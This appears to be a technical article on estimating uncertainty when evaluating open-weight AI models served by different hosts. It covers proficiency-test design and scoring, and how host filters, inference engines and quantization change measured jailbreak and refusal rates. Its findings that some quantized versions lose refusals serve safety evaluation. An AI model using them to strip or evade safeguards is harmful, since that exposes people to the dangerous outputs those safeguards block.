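Comparing two hosts by checking whether their intervals overlap wastes most of the information when both hosts answered the same questions. If a test happens to contain hard questions, both scores fall together, and the difference between them hardly changes.

Two other invented hosts each run a steadier model once on the 198 questions. The model answers 158 correctly on the first host and 150 on the second. If the results are treated as independent, the scores differ by 4.0 points with a standard error of 4.2 points, which is little evidence that the hosts differ.

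A paired analysis compares the answers question by question. Suppose the second host lost 14 questions that the first got right and gained 6 that the first got wrong. The other 178 came out the same on both and cancel. With b questions lost, c gained and n in total, the difference and its standard error are

difference = (c − b) / n = (6 − 14) / 198 = −4.0 points

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n = √(20 − 0.3) / 198 = 2.2 points

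Pairing has almost halved the standard error without extra requests, because the two hosts' results have a correlation of about 0.7. In JCGM's formula, a positive covariance reduces the uncertainty of the difference between two results.

The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.4 to +0.4 points, so the second host is probably worse but may not be. If the 20 changed answers were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time. Pairing removes the shared effect of hard and easy questions, but only repetition reduces the random variation between runs, so more runs on both hosts would help to settle whether the second is worse.

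Other shared effects cancel too. *The Price of an Explanation* compared methods that started from the same saved samples, so a lucky set helped both equally. A grader that is always slightly too strict will lower both hosts' scores by similar amounts. An inconsistent grader's errors won't cancel, because it may fail an answer from one host and pass the same answer from the other.

The host effect doesn't cancel when an evaluator compares two models on one host. Hosts configure each model separately, so a host that runs one model correctly may use the wrong template for another.

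For the same reason, an evaluator can measure a host's difference from a reference more precisely than its score on any absolute scale. JCGM gives an example from electricity, where the uncertainty of a voltage standard is 20 times smaller when metrologists express it relative to an agreed reference rather than in volts. The gain is smaller for test scores, but it is a good reason to publish a host's difference from the reference alongside its raw score.

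### Where the method strains

JCGM expects the evaluator to correct every known significant bias before drawing up the budget, and advises against widening the uncertainty to cover it. When Azure ignored the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b, every run scored too low. An evaluator who knew this and reported 80% ± 13 points would have centred the range on the wrong value. The right response is to fix the setting and rerun the test.

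Unknown faults are worse, because nobody can enter them in a budget. Evaluators should therefore finish the functional and statistical checks first.

Elicitation fits badly for a different reason. A budget assumes that errors balance out, but elicitation errors mostly lower the score, since better prompts and tools usually raise it. If an evaluator could show that better elicitation would add between 0 and 6 points, JCGM's method would add 3 points to the score and enter 6/√12, or 1.7 points, as the uncertainty. But the upper limit is usually unknown. In that case, fixing the elicitation in the definition of the measurand, or reporting the score as a lower bound, is more honest.

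Differences between hosts are also lopsided, with host E accounting for nearly all of the spread in the six-host data. Without it, the between-host standard deviation falls from 2.3 to about 0.5 points, and the expanded uncertainty in the worked budget falls from 7.4 to 5.9. ISO 5725 uses Grubbs' test to decide whether an extreme laboratory is an outlier. Host E is 1.86 standard deviations below the average, which is within the limit of 1.887 for six laboratories, so it stays in the data unless someone finds a fault.

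Scores from real hosts can be even more lopsided. Most of the GLM-5.3 versions that Artificial Analysis scored came close to the reference, but three fell far short. A single standard deviation describes this pattern poorly, because it is too wide for most hosts and too narrow for the three bad ones. ISO 5725 assumes roughly normal results. For GLM-5.3, an evaluator would do better to report the two groups separately.

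Six hosts are also too few to measure the spread accurately. According to the ISO 5725 formula for planning how many laboratories to recruit, with six hosts, four runs each and the variances above, the estimated reproducibility standard deviation could easily be 43% too high or too low. Unlimited runs on the same six hosts would reduce this error only to 35%, while four runs on each of ten hosts would reduce it to 32%. Reducing it to 16% would take about 40 hosts, and few models have that many.

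Adding hosts may provide less evidence than it seems to, because many of them run the same software. JCGM illustrates the problem with ten resistors, each calibrated against the same standard with an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. Connected in series, they have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm. Treating them as independent would give 0.32 ohms, which is wrong because any error in the standard affects all ten in the same direction. Similarly, if hosts A, B, C and F all use the same version of vLLM, their scores of 79 to 81 may be close because they share an engine. A bug in that engine would shift all four scores without widening the spread.

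JCGM's remedy is to give the shared influence its own entry in the model. For hosts, that means separate terms for the engine and for everything else the host does:

y = m + engine + host + e

To estimate the engine term, the evaluator needs hosts on several engines and has to know which engine each host uses. Many hosts don't publish this. An evaluator who has the weights can instead run the reference implementation on two or three engines and use the spread in scores as a Type B estimate.

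## Running a comparison round across hosts and evaluators

An evaluator who tests six hosts can measure how much the hosts differ, but can't tell whether their own software is at fault. If the software cuts every answer off too early, all six scores fall together and the uncertainty budget shows nothing unusual. Another evaluator has to run the same test to find a mistake like that.

Medical laboratories find such mistakes through proficiency tests, in which they all measure the same sample. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organiser, such as checking the samples, keeping results confidential and preventing participants from agreeing on an answer. A second standard, ISO 13528, describes the statistical methods.

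A proficiency test for open-weight models needs a different design from one for laboratories. A laboratory is responsible for everything between the sample and the reading, but two organisations share that responsibility for an open-weight model. A host runs the model, and an evaluator sends the questions and scores the answers.

### Separating hosts from evaluators

Organizers can use a comparison round to check whether hosts serve the model the same way, or whether evaluators measure it the same way. If each evaluator tests a different host, organizers can't separate differences between hosts from differences between evaluators. In a crossed design, every evaluator tests every host, so organizers can check both.

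The table shows invented results for three evaluators. Each tests the reference implementation and three of the six hosts from the uncertainty budget. To keep the example simple, the scores contain no random variation.

| | Reference | Host A | Host D | Host E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 80 | 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Evaluator 2 | 77 | 77 | 75 | 71 |
| Evaluator 3 | 80 | 80 | 78 | 80 |

Evaluator 2's scores are three points below evaluator 1's on every host and on the reference, so the cause is probably in evaluator 2's own software. Host E is six points below the reference for evaluators 1 and 2, which suggests a fault in the host, but evaluator 3 gets 80 on host E. Perhaps evaluator 3 uses a different request format, and host E applies the reasoning-effort setting only in that format, in which case the fault is in the combination of host and evaluator.

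Suppose evaluator 1 had tested only host D, and evaluator 2 only host A. Host D would have scored higher, 78 to 77, although host A scores two points higher whenever the same evaluator tests both.

A crossed round adds two terms to the ISO 5725 equation:

score = average + host + evaluator + combination + random error

Each evaluator has to repeat each test so that the organiser can separate the combination term from random error. With three evaluators, six hosts, a reference and four runs of each, the round takes 84 runs. In a smaller plan, which takes 36 runs, every evaluator tests the reference and a different two of the hosts. The reference results show how far each evaluator is from the others, and the organiser can correct for that before comparing hosts. This plan would miss a fault like the one on host E, because only one evaluator would test that host.

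The organiser can also send every evaluator the same saved answers to score. Any disagreement must then come from the scoring, since nobody runs the model.

### Preparing the round

The organiser first chooses a common set of tests, so that evaluators can check each other's results. The security company Irregular ran Kimi K3 on its own machines and tested it on three sets of cyber tasks (Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). UK AISI and CAISI tested the same model on ExploitBench and a simulated company network. Both evaluations may be right, but because they used different tests, neither can be used to confirm the other's numbers.

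Tasks that the model rarely completes are also a poor choice. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so a second evaluator who saw no successes, or three, would not contradict it. The average step reached (17) uses information from every attempt and is easier to compare.

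In a blood-testing round, the organiser checks that the samples are alike. ISO 13528 suggests that differences between them should be no more than 0.3 times the standard deviation used for scoring. A hosted model can change during a round, so evaluators should test each host within the same few days. The organiser can check for changes by sending each host a short set of fixed prompts at the start and end of the round.

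The organiser then assigns the value that counts as correct. It can come from many runs of the reference implementation or from a consensus of the participants.

The rules need to cover the number of runs, the reply limit, the treatment of failed requests and every decoding setting. Fixing the temperature alone is not enough. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which higher temperatures lowered one model's success rate on cyber tasks but had little effect on another's. The engine also limited which tokens the less sensitive model could choose from, which may explain the difference. In the same exercise, the uncertainty in the success rate fell little after five attempts per task, which gives a rough guide to the number of runs.

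Finally, each evaluator should submit the result for every question, the complete replies, the settings and an uncertainty estimate before seeing anyone else's results. If evaluators compare scores first, one with an unusual score may look for mistakes until the score no longer stands out, while those whose scores happen to agree won't look at all.

### Scoring the six hosts

The simplest score in ISO 13528 is the z score:

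z = (result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the round

A z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score outside that range is a warning, and a score of at least 3 in either direction calls for an investigation.

The six hosts averaged 80, 79, 81, 78, 74 and 80. If the organiser uses the ordinary mean of 78.7 and standard deviation of 2.5, host E gets a z of −1.9 and passes. Its own low score has pulled the mean down and widened the spread. Robust statistics, which a single extreme value hardly affects, avoid this. The median is 79.5. The hosts' distances from it have a median of 1.0, which the organiser multiplies by 1.483 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. Host E then gets

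z = (74 − 79.5) / 1.48 = −3.7

The median of six hosts is uncertain by about 0.76 points, according to the standard's formula. Including that uncertainty in the spread gives host E a z-score of −3.3, which still calls for an investigation.

The organiser can set the spread in advance instead of calculating it from the results. If differences of up to three points are acceptable, a spread of 1.5 points gives a three-point difference a z of 2. This is usually better for a small round, because if six hosts happened to agree closely, a spread calculated from their results would make a trivial difference look serious.

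The z score ignores how precisely each host's score is known. The E_n score takes this into account by using the expanded uncertainty, U, of both values:

E_n = (result − reference value) / √( U(result)² + U(reference)² )

A score between −1 and 1 passes. Suppose the reference value is 80, based on 16 runs, and each host's average is based on four runs. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.0 points, the expanded uncertainties are 1.0 for the reference and 2.0 for each host.

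| Host | Average | z, from consensus | E_n, from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| B | 79 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| C | 81 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| D | 78 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| E | 74 | −3.7 | −2.7 |
| F | 80 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Host D passes and host E fails on both scores. Passing doesn't show that host D is equivalent to the reference, because its 95% interval includes shortfalls of up to about four points.

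A result can also pass the E_n test because its uncertainty is overstated. If an evaluator gave host E's average an expanded uncertainty of 6 points, that average would have an E_n of −0.99 and pass. The organiser should therefore check each stated uncertainty against the variation in the submitted runs.

### When most hosts share a fault

A consensus value depends on most participants being right. Suppose hosts A, B, C and F run the same version of an inference engine, and a new bug in it lowers their scores by six points. The six averages are now 74, 73, 75, 78, 74 and 74. The median falls to 74 and the robust spread to 0.74.

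Host D, which doesn't have the bug, now gets a z of 5.4 and looks badly wrong. Host E gets a z of 0. Against the reference value of 80, host D still has an E_n of −0.9 and passes, while the other five hosts fail.

Laboratories can also share a fault, for example by buying the same faulty chemical, but an engine update can spread one to many hosts within days. A consensus still shows which hosts differ from the rest, but not which side is right.

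A reference implementation solves this only if it doesn't contain the same bug. An organiser can get some protection by running it on two engines, and should delay scoring if the results differ.

### When everyone answers the same questions

The formula for E_n assumes that the errors in the two values are independent. In a model evaluation they usually aren't, because the host and the reference answer the same questions.

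The 2.0 and 1.0 used above include only the variation between runs, so they avoid the problem. An evaluator who follows the usual advice for reporting a score would also include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which was about 2.0 points in the earlier example. The expanded uncertainties would then be 4.5 for the host and 4.2 for the reference, and host E would get

E_n = −6 / √(4.5² + 4.2²) = −0.98

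A host whose score is six points too low would pass, because the formula counts the effect of the questions twice, an effect that should cancel. To prevent this, the organiser can ask participants to list the uncertainty from the questions separately and leave it out of E_n. The paired method for comparing two hosts also works, provided everyone submits results for each question.

If one language model grades every answer, the uncertainty about its strictness should stay out of E_n too.

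### The joint exercises of government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has come closest to running proficiency tests for language models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since completed three joint exercises to improve testing methods rather than rank evaluators.

| Exercise | Models | Who ran them | What the design can compare |
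|---|---|---|---|
| First | Llama 3.1 405B | The US, UK and Singapore | Evaluators, together with their hosting |
| Second, languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | Graders, and set-ups in two languages |
| Second, cyber | Mistral Large | The UK | Languages |
| Third, fraud and data leakage | Two unnamed models, one open-weight | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Graders and languages |
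| Third, cyber | Two unnamed open models | The UK, EU and Australia | Evaluators, on a shared baseline |

The first exercise best shows what a comparison round can find. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that all three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Singapore scored 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the answers together and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted answers and limited the length of replies. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

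The spread between the three institutes fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. The 3.4-point spread better indicates how far to trust a score from one evaluator, because an evaluator working alone has no other logs to compare with its own. An organiser should always keep the original results, as the Network did, because once participants have corrected their software together, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the value is right.

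Some disagreement probably remained. The Network doesn't define its uncertainties of ±0.6 for the UK and ±0.5 for the US, but they match one standard error for a test of 1,319 questions. Doubling them gives an E_n of −1.02 for the UK against the US, just outside the limit. Both institutes used the same questions, so the real disagreement is stronger than this E_n suggests. Singapore published no uncertainty, so E_n can't be calculated for its result.

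On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The US institute asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time on the instructions. Its score was 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK. The institutes were in effect measuring different things, so none of these results is a mistake. The rules of a proficiency test have to settle such choices, or participants will fail for disagreeing about what is being measured.

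*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the second exercise, which mostly compared graders. Singapore collected answers to potentially harmful prompts in ten languages, and a language model and human graders then judged the same text. On 400 Japanese answers from one model, the automated judge accepted 359 and the human graders 319. The judge missed 40 of the 81 answers that people considered unacceptable and rejected none that they accepted. The choice of grader alone therefore changed the score by ten percentage points. The gap might have been larger if the human graders had not been able to see the judge's verdicts.

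Different institutes graded different languages, so a difference between two languages could come from the graders. In one case, the model gave similar answers in English and French about disabling copyright protection, but only the English grader found the answer too vague to be useful to an attacker. In the third exercise, Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's grading of the English answers, which is a step towards a crossed design.

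Japan and Australia repeated the second exercise's tests in Japanese and Mandarin with the same settings but slightly different inference set-ups. This was the Network's most direct attempt to measure the effect of hosting, but neither the executive summary nor the methodological findings in Vij and colleagues give a figure for that effect.

Agreeing on the set-up beforehand saves work later. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the institutes agreed on the prompts for the second exercise's cyber tests at the start and found the results quicker to review than in the first exercise.

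In the third exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia ran the same baseline on two sets of cyber tasks, with ten attempts at each task. Each institute then varied different settings. This shares the work efficiently but ties each setting to the institute that varied it, so a slight fault in one institute's machines could look like an effect of its setting. The shared baseline allows a check for this. The main statistical analysis in Seah and colleagues includes terms for the model, task, temperature, prompt, tools and token limit, but not for the institute.

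The exercise also revealed faults in the tasks. One prompt told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Such a fault lowers every participant's score but leaves the comparison between them mostly intact. In another task, the agent couldn't download a file that was available through a web browser. If only one participant's machines have this problem, the scores are no longer comparable, so investigators should check the environment before blaming a host.

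None of the three exercises crossed evaluators with hosts. They also used different models and mostly different tests, so they can't show whether agreement is improving. Laboratories usually take part in proficiency tests regularly, and a series of small negative z scores can reveal a bias that no single round would. The Network could get the same benefit by keeping one test and one archived reference implementation in every round, alongside whatever is new. Rounds can also be smaller. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* describes a follow-up that Singapore and South Korea ran on data leakage by AI agents.

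### Two scores for GLM-5.2

Two official assessments published in July 2026 gave different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. CAISI (2026) scored the model at 21.4% in an assessment completed on 8 July and published on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July, lists GLM-5.2 at 24% for comparison. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the second score as 24.4%, so the difference is about three points.

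The joint assessment doesn't mention the earlier score or explain the difference. The table lists what a reader would need to explain it.

| Information | CAISI, 8 July | Joint assessment, 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI, without saying who ran GLM-5.2 |
| Host | CAISI's own cloud servers | Not given |
| Precision | FP8 | Not given |
| Inference engine | Not given | Not given |
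| Test software | CAISI's version of ExploitBench in Inspect, with an option called AutoNudge on | Not given |
| Budget | 300 messages per task | Not given |
| Scoring | Share of available flags captured, with 16 kinds of flag | A "success rate", with no formula |
| Attempts per task | Not given | Not given |
| Uncertainty | ±0.9, apparently a standard error | A 95% interval, shown only on a chart |
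| Results for each task | Not given | Not given for GLM-5.2 |

E_n can't show whether chance explains the gap, because the joint assessment doesn't give an uncertainty for GLM-5.2. If its standard error were also 0.9, E_n would be about 1.2 using The Decoder's figure and 1.0 using the rounded one. These values are borderline and depend on an assumed uncertainty, and the calculation doesn't account for both assessments using the same 41 tasks. The joint assessment's page also gives an update date of 12 August but doesn't list what changed.

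The difference doesn't affect the joint assessment's main conclusions. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, well above either score for GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

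The difference between GLM-5.2's two scores matters to anyone who combines the two documents. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 7.8 points within the joint assessment. Using GLM-5.2's score from CAISI's earlier report would increase that lead to 10.8 points, more than a third larger. Until the institutes publish the missing details, readers should compare models only within one assessment. The most useful addition would be the results for each task, which would show whether GLM-5.2 did slightly better on many tasks in the joint assessment or much better on a few.

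## Interpreting dangerous-capability and safeguard results from different hosts

A government that restricted every model scoring above 23% on ExploitBench would restrict GLM-5.2 based on one of its two scores (24%) but not the other (21.4%). Readers therefore need to know whether a result describes the weights or only one host's service.

If a model writes a working exploit on a host that runs the published weights unaltered, the weights have that ability, and everyone who downloads them has access to it. A failure is much weaker evidence that the weights lack the ability, because a host can score well below the developer's own API, as DigitalOcean did on Terminal-Bench.

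Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so they carry over to any host, although users can remove them. A host's own filters apply only on that host, and they are one reason for CAISI's warning about tests through an API.

| Result on one host | What an evaluator can conclude about the weights |
|---|---|
| High dangerous-capability score | They have at least this much capability |
| Low dangerous-capability score | Little, until the evaluator has ruled out faults, blocks and refusals |
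| Model answers many harmful requests | Their trained refusals are weak in at least this configuration |
| Model answers few harmful requests | Little, until the evaluator has separated refusals from filters and failed replies |

In both kinds of evaluation, an alarming result transfers to other hosts better than a reassuring one.

### What MLCommons counts as the system

MLCommons makes safety claims about a "system under test" in one specific use, not about weights alone. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) explains that the benchmark doesn't measure a model's safety "in general", because the same model may behave differently depending on how, where and for whom someone deploys it. Version 0.5 left out guardrails and filters for simplicity.

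*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) covers jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. It defines the system under test as whatever answers through the prompt interface, whether that is a bare model or a model surrounded by filters.

This definition suits someone assessing a service, but readers could easily mistake the published results for results about the weights. The benchmark covers eight open-weight models chosen from Together AI's catalogue, one of them an FP8 version. Two others were dropped when the catalogue changed. Yet the list of systems gives the "provider" of gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro as DeepSeek. If it also named the host, readers would know whose filters and settings could have affected the scores.

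### Requests that never reach the model

The AI safety organisation FAR.AI measured filtering separately from refusals. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent each of 360 harmful requests ten times to each of four closed models, without trying to get around the safeguards. They recorded how often the API blocked a request before the model generated anything, and how many requests got a usable harmful answer at least once in ten tries. The table shows results for two sets of 36 technical requests.

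| Model | Biology, blocked | Biology, answered | Cyber, blocked | Cyber, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 0 of 36 | 100% | 0 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.6% | 0 of 36 | 80.6% | 1 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 0 of 36 | 0% | 0 of 36 |
| Grok 4.5 | 80.6% | 1 of 36 | 0% | 3 of 36 |

Neither Claude Fable 5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro answered any of the cyber requests. Claude's API blocked all of them, so the test provides no evidence about what the model would have done. Gemini's API blocked none, so the model itself must have refused or given answers too weak to count.

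The figures show how much of a safeguard result can come from outside the model, but not how much hosts of open-weight models differ, because these were closed models on their developers' own APIs. If an open-weight model on a filtered host got the same result as Claude Fable 5, an evaluator would know nothing about how a private copy of that model behaves.

Blocking also varies by chance. Timm and colleagues found that an API could block a request on one try and let it through on another, so evaluators should repeat each request. They also need enough different requests, because a model that answers none of 36 could still answer up to about 8% of similar requests (one-sided 95% bound).

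### The engine can change how often a model refuses

A host without filters can still affect the result through its inference software. Pape and colleagues ran JailbreakBench, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks, on two of the models they studied. They changed only the inference engine and measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the rate varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines.

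The attacks rarely succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B on any engine. On vLLM, they succeeded 2.0% of the time against Llama and 51.8% of the time against the DeepSeek model. The choice of engine therefore could not have changed which model looked safer, but it could easily have moved the DeepSeek model across a 50% pass mark.

The cause of the 8.9-point spread is unclear because Pape and colleagues traced the effects of the extra start token and the repetition penalty only on mathematics and science questions, not on JailbreakBench. If a wrong setting caused most of the spread, a conformance test would find it and the host could fix it. If rounding caused it, the evaluator would have to include the spread in the uncertainty. One small model with weak refusals is too little evidence to assume that other models vary as much.

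### Quantization and refusals

Studies disagree about how quantization affects safeguards. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and precision from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed within two points of the original's or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common calibration-based 4-bit methods.

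The largest models may be less sensitive to quantization. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters refused harmful requests or redirected them safely 88.9% of the time in BF16, 89.7% in FP8 and 88.5% in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The developer ran these tests on its own versions, so they don't show what happens when a host quantizes the weights itself.

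The most careful of these studies found that 4-bit quantization can raise or lower a model's rate of harmful answers. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and specified the main analyses before collecting the data. The 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at recognising harm. Quantizing Qwen2.5 3B raised its rate of harmful answers from 18.0% to 24.2% in a test designed to make refusing difficult. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

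| Model and source | Version | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, Reflection | FP8 | Refusals and redirections up 0.8 points |
| Beam, Reflection | NVFP4 | Refusals and redirections down 0.4 points |
| Three small models, Kaya | 8-bit | No significant change |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Kaya | Standard 4-bit | Harmful answers up 6.2 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Kaya | Standard 4-bit | Harmful answers down 10.3 points |
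| Llama 3.2 3B, Kaya | AWQ | No significant change |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Kadadekar | AWQ | Refusals down 22.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Kadadekar | GPTQ | Refusals down 68.2 points |

The two AWQ results for Llama 3.2 3B look contradictory. Different prompts and judges may explain part of the gap, but the studies also tested different files, and Kaya's experiments suggest that this matters. When Kaya replaced the rounding errors in a 4-bit model with shuffled or random errors of the same size, refusals hardly changed on average. Reversing the sign of the real errors tended to reverse their effect. The exact pattern of rounding therefore seems to matter more than the number of bits, and a host that quantizes a model in its own way creates a version whose refusals nobody has tested.

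Other tests can't replace testing refusals directly. The GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B whose refusal rate fell 68 points gained 8.5 points on a measure of answer quality. Kaya also made a version of Llama 3.2 3B with half the usual rounding error. Its average log-probability per token changed by 0.005, which a perplexity check would probably miss, but its rate of harmful answers fell by 5.8 points.

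Kaya and Kadadekar found similar null results for Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on personal computers. Kaya found no significant change in the two models tested, and none of Kadadekar's six models changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points, according to the automated judge. However, Kadadekar still rejected one of the six after the full set of safety checks.

### Changed answers and changed rates

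An evaluator comparing a host with the reference can look at each request separately. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which concerns compression of the memory an engine uses for earlier tokens, proposes this measure:

conditional flip rate = requests the original refused but the compressed version answered / requests the original refused

The conditional flip rate is the share of the reference implementation's refusals that become answers on another host. It can exaggerate the host's overall effect because it leaves out requests that the reference answers and the host refuses. Suppose the reference refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. The host answers six of those 90 but refuses five of the ten that the reference answered. The conditional flip rate is 6/90, or 6.7%, although the host refuses only one fewer request in total.

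Kaya's 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts with no significant change in the overall rate. Random sampling has a similar effect. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at a temperature of zero to 23.6% at 1.0. Because opposite changes can cancel out in the overall rate, evaluators should count changes in each direction and compare them with the changes between two runs of the reference implementation.

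A model can also appear safer because it works badly. *The Instability of Safety* recorded the fewest harmful answers at the highest temperature, but warns that the model may have become less coherent. Maple and colleagues similarly found that three large models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the plain requests. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them. Running an ordinary capability test on the same host helps to tell these explanations apart.

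### Recording refusals, blocks and failures separately

A single "refusal rate" hides most of these differences. The table shows invented results for 200 harmful requests sent to a reference implementation and two hosts of the same model.

| Outcome | Reference | Host X | Host Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host blocked the request or reply | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Model refused | 120 | 41 | 102 |
| Model gave a harmful answer | 80 | 69 | 68 |
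| Error, or an empty or cut-off reply | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Hosts X and Y gave almost the same number of harmful answers, but host X has a filter, while host Y is just unreliable. Someone who re-sent the 30 failed requests to host Y would probably get about 12 more harmful answers, bringing host Y's total level with the reference.

Host X's filter blocked 90 of the 200 requests, and its model refused 41 of the remaining 110, or 37%, compared with 60% of all 200 for the reference. The lower rate could reflect damage to the trained refusals, or the filter may have caught mainly the most obvious requests, which the model would have refused anyway. To tell which, the evaluator has to compare refusals on the same 110 requests. If the reference refused 40 of those and 80 of the 90 blocked requests, the model refuses almost equally often on Host X and the reference, and the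 filter prevented only about ten harmful answers.

Telling a filter's block from the model's own refusal can be difficult. Some APIs return an error code or a notice that a filter stopped the reply. Others return a polite sentence that looks like the model's own words. Signs of a filter include identical wording across unrelated requests, no reasoning tokens and an unusually fast reply. An evaluator with the weights can also calculate how likely the reference implementation was to produce that sentence. When the source remains unclear, the report should count the reply in a separate row for "refusal of unknown origin".

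Cut-off replies need their own category because they are hard to judge. In Kaya's tests, which limited replies to 128 tokens, the automated judge disagreed with the human labels on 27.9% of cut-off replies and 12.9% of complete ones. A host's short reply limit could therefore change a safeguard score even if the model's tendency to comply stays the same.

Some replies open with a refusal and then help anyway. Maple and colleagues therefore score each reply twice, once for whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and once for whether it provides useful help. A reply that condemns an attack and then explains it still counts as unsafe.

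Their automated judge also shows why evaluators should check verdicts on each host. On 859 replies labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If these rates had held throughout the benchmark, the measured unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%, but it was 18.7% under attack. The judge's error rates must therefore depend on which replies it sees, so a correction calculated on one host may be wrong for another.

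### Guard bands

Once the evaluator has a clean result, someone may have to compare it with a limit. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the committee behind the uncertainty guide, explains how. If drinking water may contain at most 10 micrograms of lead per litre, a laboratory might pass only samples that measure below 8. This margin of 2 micrograms per litre, called a guard band, makes it unlikely that a sample over the limit will pass because of measurement error.

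Suppose a government considers a score of 30% on an exploit test to be a cause for concern, and a model scores 24%. To be 95% confident that the true score is below 30%, the evaluator calculates a one-sided upper bound:

upper bound = score + 1.645 × standard uncertainty

The guard band is 1.645 times the standard uncertainty. An evaluator can subtract it from the limit to find the highest score that rules out concern.

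| Standard uncertainty | Guard band | Highest score that rules out concern | Upper bound for a score of 24% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 points | 6.6 points | 23.4% | 30.6% | Cannot rule out concern |
| 2.5 points | 4.1 points | 25.9% | 28.1% | Rules out concern |

The model's score is the same in both rows, but only the second measurement is precise enough to be reassuring. The evaluator can also use a guard band above the limit. With an uncertainty of 4.0 points, a score above 36.6% would confirm the concern with the same confidence. Scores between 23.4% and 36.6% are inconclusive, and the government should decide in advance whether to pay for more testing or treat the model as dangerous in the meantime.

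If the uncertainty comes entirely from variation between runs, cutting it from 4.0 to 2.5 points takes about two and a half times as many runs. If it comes from differences between hosts, running the reference implementation would help more than adding runs.

A guard band covers only the uncertainties in the budget. If the host blocked 10% of the tasks and the evaluator scored them as failures, the model's score without the filter could be from 24% to 34% before counting any other uncertainty. Similarly, the bound of 28.1% applies only to the configuration tested. If an attacker could add five points by training the model further, the bound would rise to 33.1% and would no longer be reassuring.

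Safeguard comparisons often test whether a host protects users as well as the reference does. Kaya tested for equivalence with a margin of five points. In the test designed to make refusing difficult, Llama 3.2 3B met this standard when the automated judge supplied the verdicts (90% interval from −3.0 to +3.0). With the much smaller set of human labels, the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, too wide to show equivalence.

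### Which mistake costs more

The choice of 95% confidence implies a judgment about costs. Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous model costs R times as much as wrongly raising an alarm. If p is the probability that the true score is above the limit, acting on the concern has the lower expected cost when

p > 1 / (1 + R)

With R = 19, the cut-off is 5%, which matches the one-sided 95% bound. If the uncertainty is normally distributed, a score of 24% with an uncertainty of 4.0 points leaves a 6.7% chance that the true score is above 30%, so the government should act. With an uncertainty of 2.5 points, the chance is 0.8%, which is below the cut-off. If R were 9, the cut-off would be 10%, and neither result would justify action.

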